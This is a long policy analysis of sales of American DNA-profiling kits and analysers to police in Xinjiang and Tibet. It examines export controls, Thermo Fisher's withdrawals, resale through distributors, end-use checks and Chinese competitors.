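The import ban rests on the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, but the department's reasons were partly about surveillance. It said that the companies help the Xinjiang government build and run mass surveillance using data from genetic material, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026). It argued that genetic testing makes it easier to monitor and repress minorities, and that forced labour is part of that repression. It also alleged a more direct link, that the companies either obtain materials from Xinjiang or work with its government to recruit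 or move forced labourers, according to ABC News' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (2026).

In June, BGI Group (2026) called the claim of government or military control false and said it was privately owned. John Moolenaar calls BGI China's "state-controlled DNA collection company" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026). In October, BGI rejected "all allegations" and denied engaging in any form of forced labour. The quoted statement discussed labour in detail but included nothing specific about genetic testing in Xinjiang. MGI Tech promised to challenge its listing, according to *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting* (Ma, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called the forced labour charge a "huge lie", according to *China opposes US blacklisting of three Chinese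 firms* (Ma, 2026).

Even if every American allegation is true, an import ban does not limit what Chinese police can buy, because police in Henan can buy from Shenzhen without going through American customs. MGI told Ma that the United States was a limited part of its business and that sales elsewhere continued as usual. The ban may put pressure on a company that wants American customers, and it keeps American money out of a business that may serve repression. Those are reasonable aims, but a company that loses foreign customers may also come to depend more on the Chinese state.

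| Date | American measure | What it restricts | Effect on Chinese police purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Entity List: Xinjiang police | American goods going to them | Direct, in Xinjiang only |
| June 2020 to November 2023 | Entity List: forensic institute | American goods going to it | Direct, until the removal |
| July 2020, March 2023 | Entity List: BGI units | American goods going to them | Indirect, through the parts that BGI can buy |
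| July 2024 | Proposed rule on foreign police | Goods on the control list | None, as it is not in force |
| December 2025 | BIOSECURE Act | Federal money for listed companies | None |
| June 2026 | Pentagon list | Reputation and federal business | None |
| October 2026 | Import ban on three BGI companies | Goods entering the United States | None |

The last three measures cost American makers of DNA kits nothing and may help them by weakening a competitor. Controls on these companies' own sales to Chinese police have made no comparable progress since 2019.

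### A rule that governments can bargain with

Critics of this view say that governments apply export controls selectively, and their best example is the removal of the forensic institute. A second is the affiliates rule, which the Commerce Department issued in autumn 2025 to extend Entity List restrictions to many subsidiaries of listed bodies. Without the rule, a listed body may be able to buy through an unlisted company it owns.

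The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) reported both the extension and a longer trade truce, under which China also delayed its export controls on rare earths. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, found that in this period the government used export controls more as a tool of foreign policy and less as a response to national security concerns.

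Diplomacy does not explain every decision. Homeland Security announced the ban on BGI's goods shortly before Trump and Xi were expected to meet in Shenzhen, BGI's home city, and a government anxious to please Beijing would have waited. But the pattern is clear enough to matter to a supplier. Because the legal test is American foreign policy interests, an organization can lawfully come off the list when those interests change, just as it can when the abuse ends.

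The bargaining over fentanyl does not show that the listings were mistakes. The police in Xinjiang had taken blood from people they did not suspect of a crime, and that is as good a reason to refuse them kits now as it was before. But the objection does show that a supplier cannot treat a buyer's absence from the list as evidence about that buyer.

### DNA from immigration detainees

The US government also weakens its authority on this subject by collecting DNA from immigration detainees. Customs and Border Protection, which now stops BGI's goods at the border, takes samples from the people it detains there. In *Raiding the Genome*, the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown's law school argues that the government is abusing its immigration powers to amass DNA for future policing.

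Since 2020 the federal government has required DNA from all non-citizens whom immigration authorities arrest or detain, and a person who refuses may face prosecution. *Thermo Fisher Scientific Inc*, a profile by the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, gives figures on the scale of collection. Homeland Security agencies added 7,000 samples to the FBI's database in 2018, and in 2020 the Justice Department expected them to add about 750,000 a year. The FBI held 3.34 million profiles by December 2025, which works out at roughly 550,000 a year since 2020. That is below the forecast but about eighty times the 2018 figure.

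Thermo Fisher is a main supplier here too. All of these samples go to the FBI's laboratory, and 18 of the 38 kits the FBI lists for its database belong to the company or its subsidiaries. In 2023 the FBI gave one subsidiary, Life Technologies, a contract for chemicals worth up to $15.9 million, about a hundred times the August 2022 order from Tibet. The laboratory also tests samples from criminal cases, so only part of that money pays for the immigration samples.

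Immigration officers have also used a Thermo Fisher machine, the RapidHIT ID, to test whether adults and children who cross the border together are related. The government said the purpose was to catch people who falsely claim to be a family. It calls the test voluntary, but officers may count a refusal against the family. The programme destroys the cheek swabs once the results are in and does not add the profiles to the FBI's database, but Homeland Security keeps a record of the results.

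The government justifies the main programme on the grounds that a DNA profile, like a fingerprint, helps to identify a detainee and may link that person to an unsolved crime. Congress authorised the collection in 2005, and the Justice Department argued in 2020 that exempting most immigration detainees had let some offenders go undetected. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Supreme Court voted five to four to accept a similar comparison with fingerprints for people arrested for serious crimes.

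The comparison with fingerprinting is weaker for someone in administrative detention, who may only have overstayed a visa. The FBI can keep searching that person's DNA profile after the detention ends. Unlike a fingerprint, the profile can also point to a parent, child or sibling.

Still, the American programme differs from the Chinese ones in important ways. The American government adds people to its database after an arrest or detention, whereas Chinese police sampled people because of where they lived or who their fathers were. It holds far fewer profiles and does not combine them with family trees to cover whole paternal lines. American lawyers can challenge the programme in court and researchers can publish reports against it, which nobody in Tibet can do.

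These differences justify treating the Chinese programmes as worse. But neither government requires suspicion of a crime before it takes a person's DNA and keeps the profile. That makes the US government a poor judge of where the limit should lie. Its export rules also could not restrain its own agencies, because a kit sold to the FBI's laboratory does not leave the country.

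## What a supplier could have known about its buyers

All three views depend on what a supplier can find out before it sells. Defenders of lawful sales excuse a company that had no good reason to suspect its customer. People who want suppliers to check their buyers assume that a check would reveal something useful, and supporters of export controls assume that officials know more than companies do. There are enough dated records of the DNA sales to test these assumptions.

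Thermo Fisher knew that it was selling to Chinese police. *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* (Haver, 2022), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found that Thermo Fisher's Chinese subsidiaries supplied police clients directly. It is harder to establish when the company could have known that the police were profiling people they did not suspect of a crime.

### Tenders, patents, papers and advertising

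Police tenders are good evidence of who is buying what, and how much. Some also include a reason for the purchase. In 2015, for example, the Corps police asked for Promega's PowerPlex 21 to profile trace DNA. But buyers choose what reason to state, and Lawrence Kobilinsky, a forensic DNA expert in New York, told ChinaFile that a purchase does not itself reveal how the purchaser will use the product.

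Patents and research papers can reveal more about use, because their authors have to describe their methods. The Ministry of Public Security's researchers produced both. One Chinese official spent most of 2015 in Kenneth Kidd's laboratory at Yale and went home with DNA samples, which Kidd thought were for joint research. Biometric Update reported that the ministry's publications and patent applications showed it had used this material in its own identification research. A sales department would struggle to use patents as an early warning, though, because patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after filing.

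Suppliers read papers that use their products because the papers are good publicity. Promega's website carried the abstracts of two papers on using DNA to distinguish China's ethnic groups, including Uyghurs. For one of them, researchers had used Promega and Thermo Fisher products on samples from 211 Uyghurs in Korla, a city in Xinjiang. They reported informed consent, but other experts doubt that Uyghurs can freely consent when refusal might lead to internment. The papers are not evidence of mass DNA collection, but they show that Promega had material on its own website about the genetic study of a persecuted minority.

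In December 2021 the journal *Human Genetics* retracted a paper based on partial profiles of Tibetans, Uyghurs and others, according to The Intercept. Eight board members of another journal, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, resigned that year over its slow response to complaints about papers on Chinese ethnic groups. One of those papers had an author who worked for Tibet's regional police. Anyone who looked up that author's employer could have learned, well before the August 2022 order, that the police in Tibet were doing genetic research on the population.

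A retraction is weaker evidence of what a supplier knew than the paper itself, because it comes later. The January 2025 retraction of a Thermo Fisher study, which shareholders cited in their 2026 proposal, came after the company had stopped selling to police in Xinjiang and Tibet, so it is not evidence of what the company knew when it made those sales. It is relevant to the company's sales to police elsewhere in China since the retraction.

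The company's own advertising is the strongest evidence, because people there must have known about it. Until the Associated Press asked about it in August 2025, Thermo Fisher advertised DNA kits online to police in China as made for the country's people, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans", as Kang reported. At a forensic science conference in China in November 2017, a Thermo Fisher researcher had already described two kits as created in direct response to the ministry, according to Biometric Update's summary of the report by Dirks and Leibold. A third had been developed for the genotypes of Uyghurs, Tibetans and Hui, another mostly Muslim minority.

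There is an innocent reason to make such a kit. A marker is little help in telling people apart if most of them have the same number of repeats there, so a manufacturer looks for markers that vary within the population. Such a kit does not label anyone a Uyghur. The advertising therefore proves that the company had Uyghurs and Tibetans in mind as people whom the police would test, but not that it intended or expected mass collection. By November 2017 the company had also received a letter about how the police in Xinjiang were testing them.

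### A check on the Xinjiang order of September 2016

In September 2016 the regional police in Xinjiang issued two tenders, for 60 million and 20 million yuan ($11.6 million in total). Human Rights Watch found that the tenders covered 12 genetic analysers, 30 machines for copying DNA and 1,000 batches of profiling kits. A sales officer at a firm involved told *Nature* that Thermo Fisher made eight of the analysers and Chinese firms made the other four. The *Nature* article appears in Scientific American as *China Expands DNA Data Grab in Troubled Western Region*.

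The table separates what Thermo Fisher could have found with a know-your-customer (KYC) check when the tenders came out from what became public later.

| Subject of the check | Public in September 2016 | Public later |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | The regional police of Xinjiang, a region with a long history of repression | October 2019: the Entity List names the same police |
| Size of the order | 12 analysers, 30 copying machines, 1,000 batches of kits | May 2017: *Nature* reports a capacity of up to 2,000 samples a day |
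| The buyer's record | Scattered police notices, press reports and online complaints about DNA collection elsewhere in China | November 2016: Human Rights Watch reports that Xinjiang's police require DNA from passport applicants |
| The intended use | Nothing specific | July 2017: the Aksu government sends out guidelines for sampling all residents aged 12 to 65 |

There was some evidence about the buyer's record, but it was patchy. In 2013 police in Shandong province took DNA from more than 5,000 male students at one college, and journalists covered it. In July 2015 a police station in Jilin province announced that it had collected 247 samples from migrants. But Human Rights Watch did not compile these cases until May 2017, and none of them came from Xinjiang. The Xinjiang police also issued a notice in 2016 about collecting face, voice and DNA data, but its full text is not public and the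 notice may have come after the tenders.

The size of the order was the clearest warning sign, and the supplier was best placed to recognise it because it knew how fast its machines worked. At 2,000 samples a day, a laboratory could process about 500,000 in a 250-day working year. In late 2015, after more than a decade, China's national database held 1.5 million entries from crime scenes. A region with less than 2 per cent of the country's people was buying enough machines to process that many samples in three years.

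Suspects' samples and failed tests would account for some of the capacity, but surely not most of it. Sumio Sugano, a genomics researcher at the University of Tokyo, told *Nature* that the capacity went well beyond routine forensics. Sara Katsanis of Duke University, who studies the uses of genetic testing, was less concerned about the purchase and said any civilised nation could be expected to expand police surveillance. She worried about how the police in Xinjiang collected the DNA.

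Even so, in September 2016 a supplier could have foreseen a large police database in a repressive region, but not the collection of blood cards from nearly every resident. Xinjiang's government authorised its population registration programme in February 2017, about five months after the tenders, according to Human Rights Watch. The machines were also far too few to profile everyone quickly. At 2,000 profiles a day, every day of the year, they would have needed about 26 years to profile the 18.8 million people who attended the 2017 health checks.

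That was enough reason for a supplier to question the order. The police hung up when *Nature* called to ask why they had bought the machines, but a supplier had more leverage. It could have asked how many crime-scene samples they handled each year and held the order until they answered. It is unknown whether Thermo Fisher did so. In 2017, Human Rights Watch asked the company about any such discussions, and it replied that it did not share information about customers or their purchases.

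### How long the warnings took to work

After the Human Rights Watch report of May 2017, Thermo Fisher could no longer claim that the evidence was scattered. *Nature* named the company the same month. In June and August, Human Rights Watch wrote to the company that the police were taking DNA from people not suspected of any crime, in Xinjiang and across China. Human Rights Watch (2018) reports that the company defended the sale as legal and said it could not monitor the use of everything it made. But Human Rights Watch had also asked about its human rights policies, which it could have described without monitoring how its products were used. Senator Rubio later sent the chief executive a letter, reproduced by Vote Smart, that cited the December 2017 report on the DNA collection.

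| Warning | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang, May 2017 | Thermo Fisher's withdrawal becomes public, February 2019 | 21 months |
| Xinjiang, May 2017 | The US government lists the region's police, October 2019 | 29 months |
| Tibet, September 2022 | Thermo Fisher decides to withdraw, mid-2023, by its own account | 9 or 10 months |
| Tibet, September 2022 | The withdrawal becomes public, January 2024 | 16 months |

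The company seems to have moved about twice as fast the second time, but it also knew much more at the start. According to a letter from the International Tibet Network (2022), by November 2022 it had acknowledged supplying the police in Tibet for "criminal casework". It had already left Xinjiang over the same kind of concern.

Counting from September 2022 is also generous to the company, because ASPI's *Genomic surveillance* (Dirks and Leibold) had named Tibet as an early focus of DNA collection in June 2020. Counted from that report, the company's response took about three years, and the August 2022 order came more than two years after the warning. In fairness, the report's estimate for Tibet was much too high, but its claim that police were collecting DNA there was right, and serious enough to look into.

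The letter of June 2017 covered all of China, but in the more than nine years since, the company has announced no withdrawal outside the two regions.

The 29-month delay is a problem for supporters of export controls. American officials could draw on embassies and intelligence agencies, but they acted on Xinjiang after the company did, and they have never listed the police in Tibet. The delay may have been due more to trade and diplomacy than to missing information. Whatever the reason, a supplier that waited for the government to act would have kept selling for longer than the company did.

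### Whether a sales department could find the records

The main source for this information is the Chinese Government Procurement Network, a public website where Chinese government departments and Communist Party offices post their purchases. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) drew on some 76,000 notices about surveillance technology, dating from 2004 to May 2020. So nearly two years before the August 2022 order, journalists had shown that procurement notices could be used to trace surveillance purchases on a large scale.

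*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026), published by the Washington research group C4ADS on 29 September 2026 and widely discussed in October, used government and corporate records to trace who supplies digital surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng 2026) put the number of government procurement records at 346,298, including about 112,000 from Xinjiang, not counting the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, and about 42,000 from Tibet.

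The group had too many documents to read, so it filtered them. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) describes how the group listed 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "biometrics", and flagged any record containing at least two, since one term alone might come from a tender for school computers. The filter left 368 contracts in Xinjiang, about 0.3 per cent of the records.

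The study is about cameras and software more than DNA kits, but a kit maker could use the same method more easily. It could search for its own product names and catalogue numbers, which Chinese tenders and bids often include. Even if a search returned as many as 368 contracts, one person spending half an hour on each would finish in about five weeks, and Thermo Fisher had thousands of employees in China. According to Mind Matters, Moreau found contracts with Xinjiang's police by searching the web in the evenings, though he could not read Chinese, and thought the companies should have caught them first.

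Suppliers are more likely to lack the motive to check their buyers than the skill. A salesperson who finds a troubling tender may lose a commission, and a company that keeps a file of such tenders can no longer say that it did not know. However, the UN human rights office reads the Guiding Principles as making a company answerable for what it should have known as well, so choosing not to look is a poor defence. Kondi recommends know-your-customer (KYC) checks because her records show that sanctions on named manufacturers are less effective when police buy through domestic distributors.

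### What stays hidden

The buyers decide what to publish and can later remove it. Human Rights Watch never had access to the full text of the September 2016 tenders. Some of the official directives on DNA collection in Xinjiang disappeared from government websites within days of its December 2017 report, according to Pacific Standard's *Americans Should Be Concerned About China’s Latest Privacy Violation*. C4ADS warned that the authorities may not publish the most sensitive contracts. A supplier therefore has to save the records it finds, and it cannot assume that the police bought little in a year with few published tenders.

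A buyer may also appear unconnected to the police. Police bureaus were the listed buyers in only 55 of the 368 contracts that C4ADS flagged in Xinjiang. In Xinjiang's 2017 health checks, health authorities took blood on behalf of the police. A firm that sold blood cards to a county health office that summer would have seen an ordinary medical purchase, and would probably have approved the sale even after a careful check.

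Tender records cannot show what happens to a single kit. A laboratory might order 4,000 tests intending to use them all for casework, then use half of them when the county launches a collection drive in the spring. Its purchase records would look the same as if there had been no drive. Evidence about the buyer therefore matters more than evidence about the order. If a supplier refused sales only when it had proof that a particular box of chemicals would be used at a village school, it would never have grounds to refuse any police force, including one that had announced it was sampling kindergartens.

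## Resale, and whether end use can be checked

When a supplier refuses to sell to a police force, the police can still get its product by asking somebody else to buy it for them. Xinjiang is the best test of how well refusing works. Thermo Fisher says it stopped new sales to the region's police in March 2019, and from that October the Entity List required a licence for American goods going to them, but the police kept buying.

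### Sales to Xinjiang's police after the withdrawal

*China Still Buys American DNA Equipment for Xinjiang Despite Blocks* (New York Times, 11 June 2021) reports that Chinese firms had sold at least $521,165 worth of Thermo Fisher equipment to eight police agencies in Xinjiang since May 2019, based on ten contracts and procurement documents. On the Sunday before the article appeared, a firm in Urumqi, the regional capital, sold $40,563 worth to the police in Korla, the region's second-largest city. The police had also signed four agreements with Chinese firms selling Promega equipment, the latest in May 2021. Most of those deals included other makers' goods, so the value of the Promega equipment is unclear.

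The sums are small. At the catalogue price of $29.70 a test, $521,165 would buy about 17,500 tests, in a region where 18.8 million people attended health checks in a single year. The true total was probably higher, since the reporters could count only the documents they found. They could not establish how the police used the products.

Thermo Fisher replied that it had a "multi-level purchasing process" to keep human identification products from the Xinjiang authorities, and that its authorised distributors had agreed to follow it. It said that none of the distributors or users named in the documents was in its system. Promega's general counsel, Daniel Ghoca, wrote that the company did no business in Xinjiang and had no customers or distributors there. Promega did not answer a question about how it kept its products from the region's police.

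Both replies can be true. The documents do not show either company selling directly to the Chinese firms, all but one of which were based in Xinjiang, and it is unclear how those firms got the goods. An authorised distributor elsewhere in China may have sold to them in breach of its terms, or sold to an ordinary-looking dealer who resold the goods. Some firms may have been clearing stock bought before the withdrawal. That would explain a sale in May 2019 better than one in June 2021, because the chemicals in a kit expire. But a reseller's absence from a supplier's system shows only that the supplier did not deal with that reseller.

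American law formally covered these resales. The U.S. government's *Xinjiang Supply Chain Business Advisory* (2021) explains that the licence requirement also applies to transfers inside China when a listed body is a party. A firm in Urumqi that passed American-made kits to a listed police bureau therefore needed a U.S. licence. Such a firm had little reason to apply, and American prosecutors have little power over a small company with no business outside China.

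### From the factory to the police laboratory

The table follows a kit along a typical route and marks what the supplier has at each stage.

| Who holds the kit | Contract with the supplier | Supplier's record |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own factory and sales company | Internal | Batch number and date |
| Authorised distributor | Yes, and it can ban sales to named buyers | What the distributor ordered |
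| Local dealer | None, unless the distributor has to pass the terms on | None, unless the distributor reports its sales |
| Firm that wins the police tender | Usually none | A letter of authorisation, if the firm asked for one |
| Police laboratory | None | None, unless it asks the supplier for repairs or advice |

By default, the supplier loses track of the kit partway through the resale chain, but it can find out more if it chooses. For example, Thermo Fisher had authorised the Shanghai reseller that bid for police contracts in 2026, so it could have asked the reseller who its customers were.

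The Tibetan order of August 2022 also went through a middleman. The Intercept describes the seller as a broker that bundles surveillance technology and security equipment for police and other buyers. Anyone at Thermo Fisher who looked up the broker would have had a good idea where the kits were going. The sales data that Casper later relied on seem to have included deliveries to Tibet, whereas in 2021 the company had found no trace of the Xinjiang sales. A middleman does not always hide the buyer, and much depends on whether the supplier makes its distributors name the end user before it ships.

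Makers of other police technology have the same problem. In 2021 The Intercept reported that brokers in China were still selling phone-cracking devices from the Israeli company Cellebrite after Cellebrite said it had left the country.

### What a supplier can still control

The easiest way for a supplier to restrict resale is through its contract with the distributor. Moreau wanted to use these contracts to stop resales to sanctioned bodies. Surya Deva, a law professor who sat on the UN's working group on business and human rights, similarly suggested to The New York Times a clause banning sales to the police in Xinjiang. Distributors have a reason to comply because they want to keep their authorisation. But the supplier has to detect any breach, and it cannot do that from the distributor's own assurances, which Thermo Fisher began collecting in 2025.

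If the supplier records which batches it sent to which distributor, the batch number in a photograph of one box in a Korla laboratory would identify the distributor that sold it. A published contract is less useful because police usually sign it before the goods arrive.

Serial numbers can trace analysers in the same way, and American officials sometimes require exporters to record them. Torres Trade Law describes an export licence that required a Teledyne company to record the customer, the general location and the model or serial number of items it demonstrated in China. The government alleged that the company had not kept these records. Even a complete record shows only where a machine first went, unless someone later checks the serial number on the machine.

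A supplier usually gets a chance to ask who owns a machine when it breaks down, because a repair involves a visit from the supplier's engineer or at least a phone call. The State Department's guidance, as Ropes & Gray summarise it, advises sellers to reserve the right to refuse updates, training and support. It also advises them to limit support or disable the product remotely if they receive a credible complaint of misuse, until they have investigated. Remote disabling requires a connection to the machine, and a police laboratory has good reasons to keep its analyser off the internet.

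A supplier cannot recall an analyser that the police have paid for and installed, so the 2019 withdrawal did not remove the machines that Xinjiang's police ordered in 2016. But an analyser needs a steady supply of capillaries, gel, buffer and kits, and these consumables are the supplier's main remaining leverage.

Kits give a supplier less leverage than capillaries and gel, which have to suit the machine. Chinese makers sell kits that work on American analysers, as the Dezhou researchers' kits did. The 2026 bid in Beihai fits this pattern, combining Chinese kits with Thermo Fisher parts. One tender proves little, but it suggests that a company wanting to keep its leverage should watch the parts at least as closely as the kits.

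Thermo Fisher says its withdrawals cover human identification products, but it is unclear whether these include every capillary and bottle of gel. Hospitals and universities use analysers too, so ending sales of these parts throughout Xinjiang would harm patients and students. If the company kept selling them to hospitals, a dealer could divert some to the police.

### How an American end-use check works

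Unlike most kit makers, governments have inspectors abroad. The United States stations export control officers, who are special agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security, at its embassies and consulates. Their authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the bureau's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*, an officer can check a buyer before the government decides on a licence, or check the goods after delivery. Checks after delivery can cover goods that needed no licence, so an American-made kit in Lhasa would be eligible for one.

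The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, sets out the process:

1. An analyst at the bureau searches shipping records, licences and intelligence for risky shipments and proposes a check.
2. The bureau notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges a date with the embassy's help.
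3. The officer visits, looks for the goods and collects evidence such as photographs and invoices.
4. The officer recommends a rating, which the analyst records and a supervisor confirms. "Favorable" means that the buyer is using the goods as the rules require. "Unfavorable" means that there are signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check.
5. After a bad result, the analyst puts the buyer on an internal watch list. An unfavorable rating should also start an investigation, and an unverified one can put the buyer on the public Unverified List.

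American law gives the officer no power to enter a building in China, so step 3 depends on Chinese consent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) describes host governments that ignore requests, refuse to schedule visits or delay them. For certain licences, the importer must also obtain an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce before shipment, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. When the end user is a police force, the ministry would be vouching for another part of the Chinese state.

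Under a policy in place since October 2022, the bureau starts to put a buyer on the Unverified List if the host government has not allowed a check within 60 days of the request, according to an analysis on JD Supra. After another 60 days without a check, it starts moving the buyer to the Entity List. An exporter cannot use licence exceptions for a buyer on the Unverified List, and must get a signed statement from the buyer before shipping goods that need no licence.

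The bureau added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List that October and removed nine that it had verified. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* reports that the bureau later removed 27 more. Those removals suggest the threat works on organisations that want American goods, since they gain from persuading their government to admit an inspector.

The timetable could also apply to Tibet, whose police are not on any American list. If the bureau asked to see what the Lhasa police had done with American-made kits and China refused, the refusal could become grounds for listing them, even without proof of abuse.

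### Eleven officers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, of which 54 were pre-licence checks and 1,786 took place after shipment. The bureau has eleven export control officer posts worldwide, two of them in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. The Beijing office also covers South Korea. The officers did about 88 per cent of the checks, or roughly 150 each.

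The most recent figures for China come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) and cover China and Hong Kong together.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Post-shipment checks | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
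| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

The number of checks almost quadrupled in the fiscal year that began in October 2022, when the 60-day policy came in. Even so, the table overstates the bureau's work. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in its files when the auditors looked, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results, analysts had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list, and the bureau's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

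In its reply to the Russia audit, the bureau objected to comparisons with total exports, because most exports are outside its authority or pose little risk. That is a fair point. The bureau also pointed out that almost 20 per cent of its checks related to Russia and Belarus had bad results. But 94 of those 132 results were unverified and only 38 were unfavorable, so in most cases the officers had failed to find out whether there was misuse.

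According to Mondaq, the bureau has requested funding for 40 more officers abroad in its 2027 fiscal year budget, which could allow more inspections. But a few thousand dollars' worth of DNA profiling chemicals is still unlikely to be a high priority, because the bureau focuses on high-risk goods with military uses, emerging technologies and regions of strategic concern.

### What an inspector would see in a police laboratory

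Suppose an officer does get into a county police laboratory in Tibet and finds a technician running samples on an analyser whose serial number matches the invoice. The officer can confirm that the machine is where the buyer said it would be and that a police laboratory is using it for DNA profiling. The rating could well be favorable on those facts.

The officer still does not know whose samples the machine is processing. The samples are labeled only with code numbers, and a villager's DNA profile looks just like a suspect's. The officer would need the register that links codes to names, the case files that explain why the police took each sample, and a way to question the people sampled. A police force is unlikely to open its case files to a foreign official. It also knows the date of the visit in advance and can run only casework that day.

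Kits are even harder to check, because a laboratory that has used them up has only empty boxes to show. Under the bureau's rules, a buyer who cannot produce the goods has to document what happened to them, so the officer can compare the number of tests received with the number accounted for. If the laboratory received 4,000 tests and its register lists 2,500 samples from crime scenes and suspects, repeats and control samples might account for another 500. The officer could then ask about the remaining 1,000. This is the most useful check available, but it relies on the police's own register, and they could have entered the villagers as suspects.

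### Why auditors left Xinjiang

Wang and Moreau want independent audits of Chinese forensic laboratories before sales resume. The nearest precedent is the labour audit, in which a company such as a clothing brand pays an outside firm to inspect a factory and interview its workers. In September 2020, five organisations, including Bureau Veritas of France and TÜV SÜD of Germany, said that they would no longer inspect supply chains in Xinjiang, according to *China's "Untenable Operating Environment" for Business in Xinjiang*. The Wall Street Journal reported that three of the five had conducted or commissioned labour audits there.

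The auditors could not work freely. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2020), summarising an American government advisory, mentions that auditors were detained, harassed and required to use government translators. According to remarks quoted in the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, no audit in Xinjiang can escape government oversight, so workers cannot talk without fear of reprisal.

The pressure extended beyond on-site inspections. In April 2021 Chinese authorities spent several days interrogating at least seven people who worked in China with Verité, an American labour rights organisation, according to Axios' *State Dept. fears Chinese threats to labor auditors* (2021).

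Labour audits are unreliable even without this interference. Human Rights Watch (2020) cites a legal case against the auditing firm TÜV Rheinland over its failure to detect the dangers at Rana Plaza. The building, in Bangladesh, collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,135 factory workers.

A police laboratory would be harder to audit than a factory. Factory owners want foreign orders, which gives auditors some leverage, and the people who might intimidate witnesses are at least not the ones under inspection. In a DNA audit, the police under inspection could intimidate the witnesses themselves, because auditors would have to interview people whom officers had told to give blood, in villages where the same officers work. In Xinjiang and Tibet, a halt to sales pending a credible audit would therefore amount to an indefinite ban. That may be the right policy, but its supporters should defend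 it as a ban.

### Higher costs and a trail of documents

Defenders of withdrawal can reply that imperfect control is still worth having. Police who buy from unauthorised dealers probably pay more and wait longer, and they may have no technical support when the analyser fails. This is plausible, but there seems to be no published comparison of what Xinjiang's police paid for the same kit before and after 2019. The police contracts that researchers have already collected might make that comparison possible.

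It is clearer that a refusal to sell makes later sales more revealing. A sale of Thermo Fisher products to the Korla police would have been ordinary business in 2018, but by June 2021 a $40,563 sale was a sign that somebody had broken a distributor's terms, evaded American law or found a gap in both. The sale also led to an article in a national newspaper, in which Senator Rubio called for licensing requirements and export controls.

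Evidence of this kind is useful only if somebody follows it up. The Chinese contracts named the resellers, so Thermo Fisher could have asked each of its distributors in China whether it had sold to them, directly or through a dealer. The company replied that the names were not in its system, but their absence was the reason to start such an enquiry. If Thermo Fisher withdrew one distributor's authorisation over a $40,563 sale, it would warn all the others at very little cost to a company of its size.

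## Whether withdrawal changes what the state can do

Even if Thermo Fisher closed every gap in its distribution network, police in China could still profile people, because Chinese companies also make kits and analysers. How much a refusal limits the police depends on how good those products are and when the refusal comes.

### Chinese kits and analysers

Before 2006, Chinese laboratories imported all their profiling kits, according to Ping An Securities (2019) in *法医DNA检测行业全景图*, a report for investors on the forensic DNA industry. That year Zheng Weiguo founded AGCU, whose kit the Dezhou researchers used. He had worked in the United States for Applied Biosystems, now a Thermo Fisher brand, and the Ministry of Public Security had asked him in 2004 to help develop its DNA database, according to *Inside China's DNA dragnet*.

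AGCU's revenue more than tripled before Thermo Fisher's first withdrawal, from 36 million yuan in 2014 to 119 million in 2018. By late 2019 the company was selling to more than 400 laboratories, including police and court laboratories. China's police had 583 DNA laboratories in 2016.

The police also have a Chinese analyser, the GA118, which two of the ministry's institutes developed and put into use in December 2013. The US government later added one of them, the Institute of Forensic Science, to the Entity List and then removed it. Ping An's analysts rated the GA118 as equal to Thermo Fisher's 3500 and more competitive on price. They were recommending the industry to investors and gave no test results, so their rating is weak evidence. In 2020 Dirks and Leibold found that foreign companies still dominated equipment sales, although Chinese makers were making significant inroads. Even if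 the GA118 was as good and cheaper, many police laboratories were still buying foreign equipment.

No figures seem to have been published on the Chinese makers' share of police purchases, before or after 2019. Ping An estimated the size of the market but did not break it down by supplier. It is therefore unclear whether Thermo Fisher's withdrawal sped up the switch to Chinese products, though a count of the procurement records might settle the question.

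Recent orders show that police buy from both Chinese and foreign makers. In January 2025 the police in Luoyang, Henan, signed a contract with the Chinese maker Microread for 8,000 ordinary tests and 6,800 Y-STR tests. In August 2026 the Shanghai reseller that offered two Thermo Fisher kits to the Baoshan police listed two similar kits from the Chinese maker Ningbo Health Gene in the same declaration, so those police could change makers without changing dealers.

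### Price, quality and compatibility

The Chinese kits cost less. Microread charged the Luoyang police 13,000 yuan for 200 tests, or 65 yuan each. In November 2025 a bidder in Hebi, also in Henan, offered a Thermo Fisher kit for the same kind of work at 18,500 yuan for 200 tests, or 92.5 yuan each. The Microread figure is a contract price and the Thermo Fisher figure only an offer, but a 30 per cent gap is large enough to suggest that police who switch save money.

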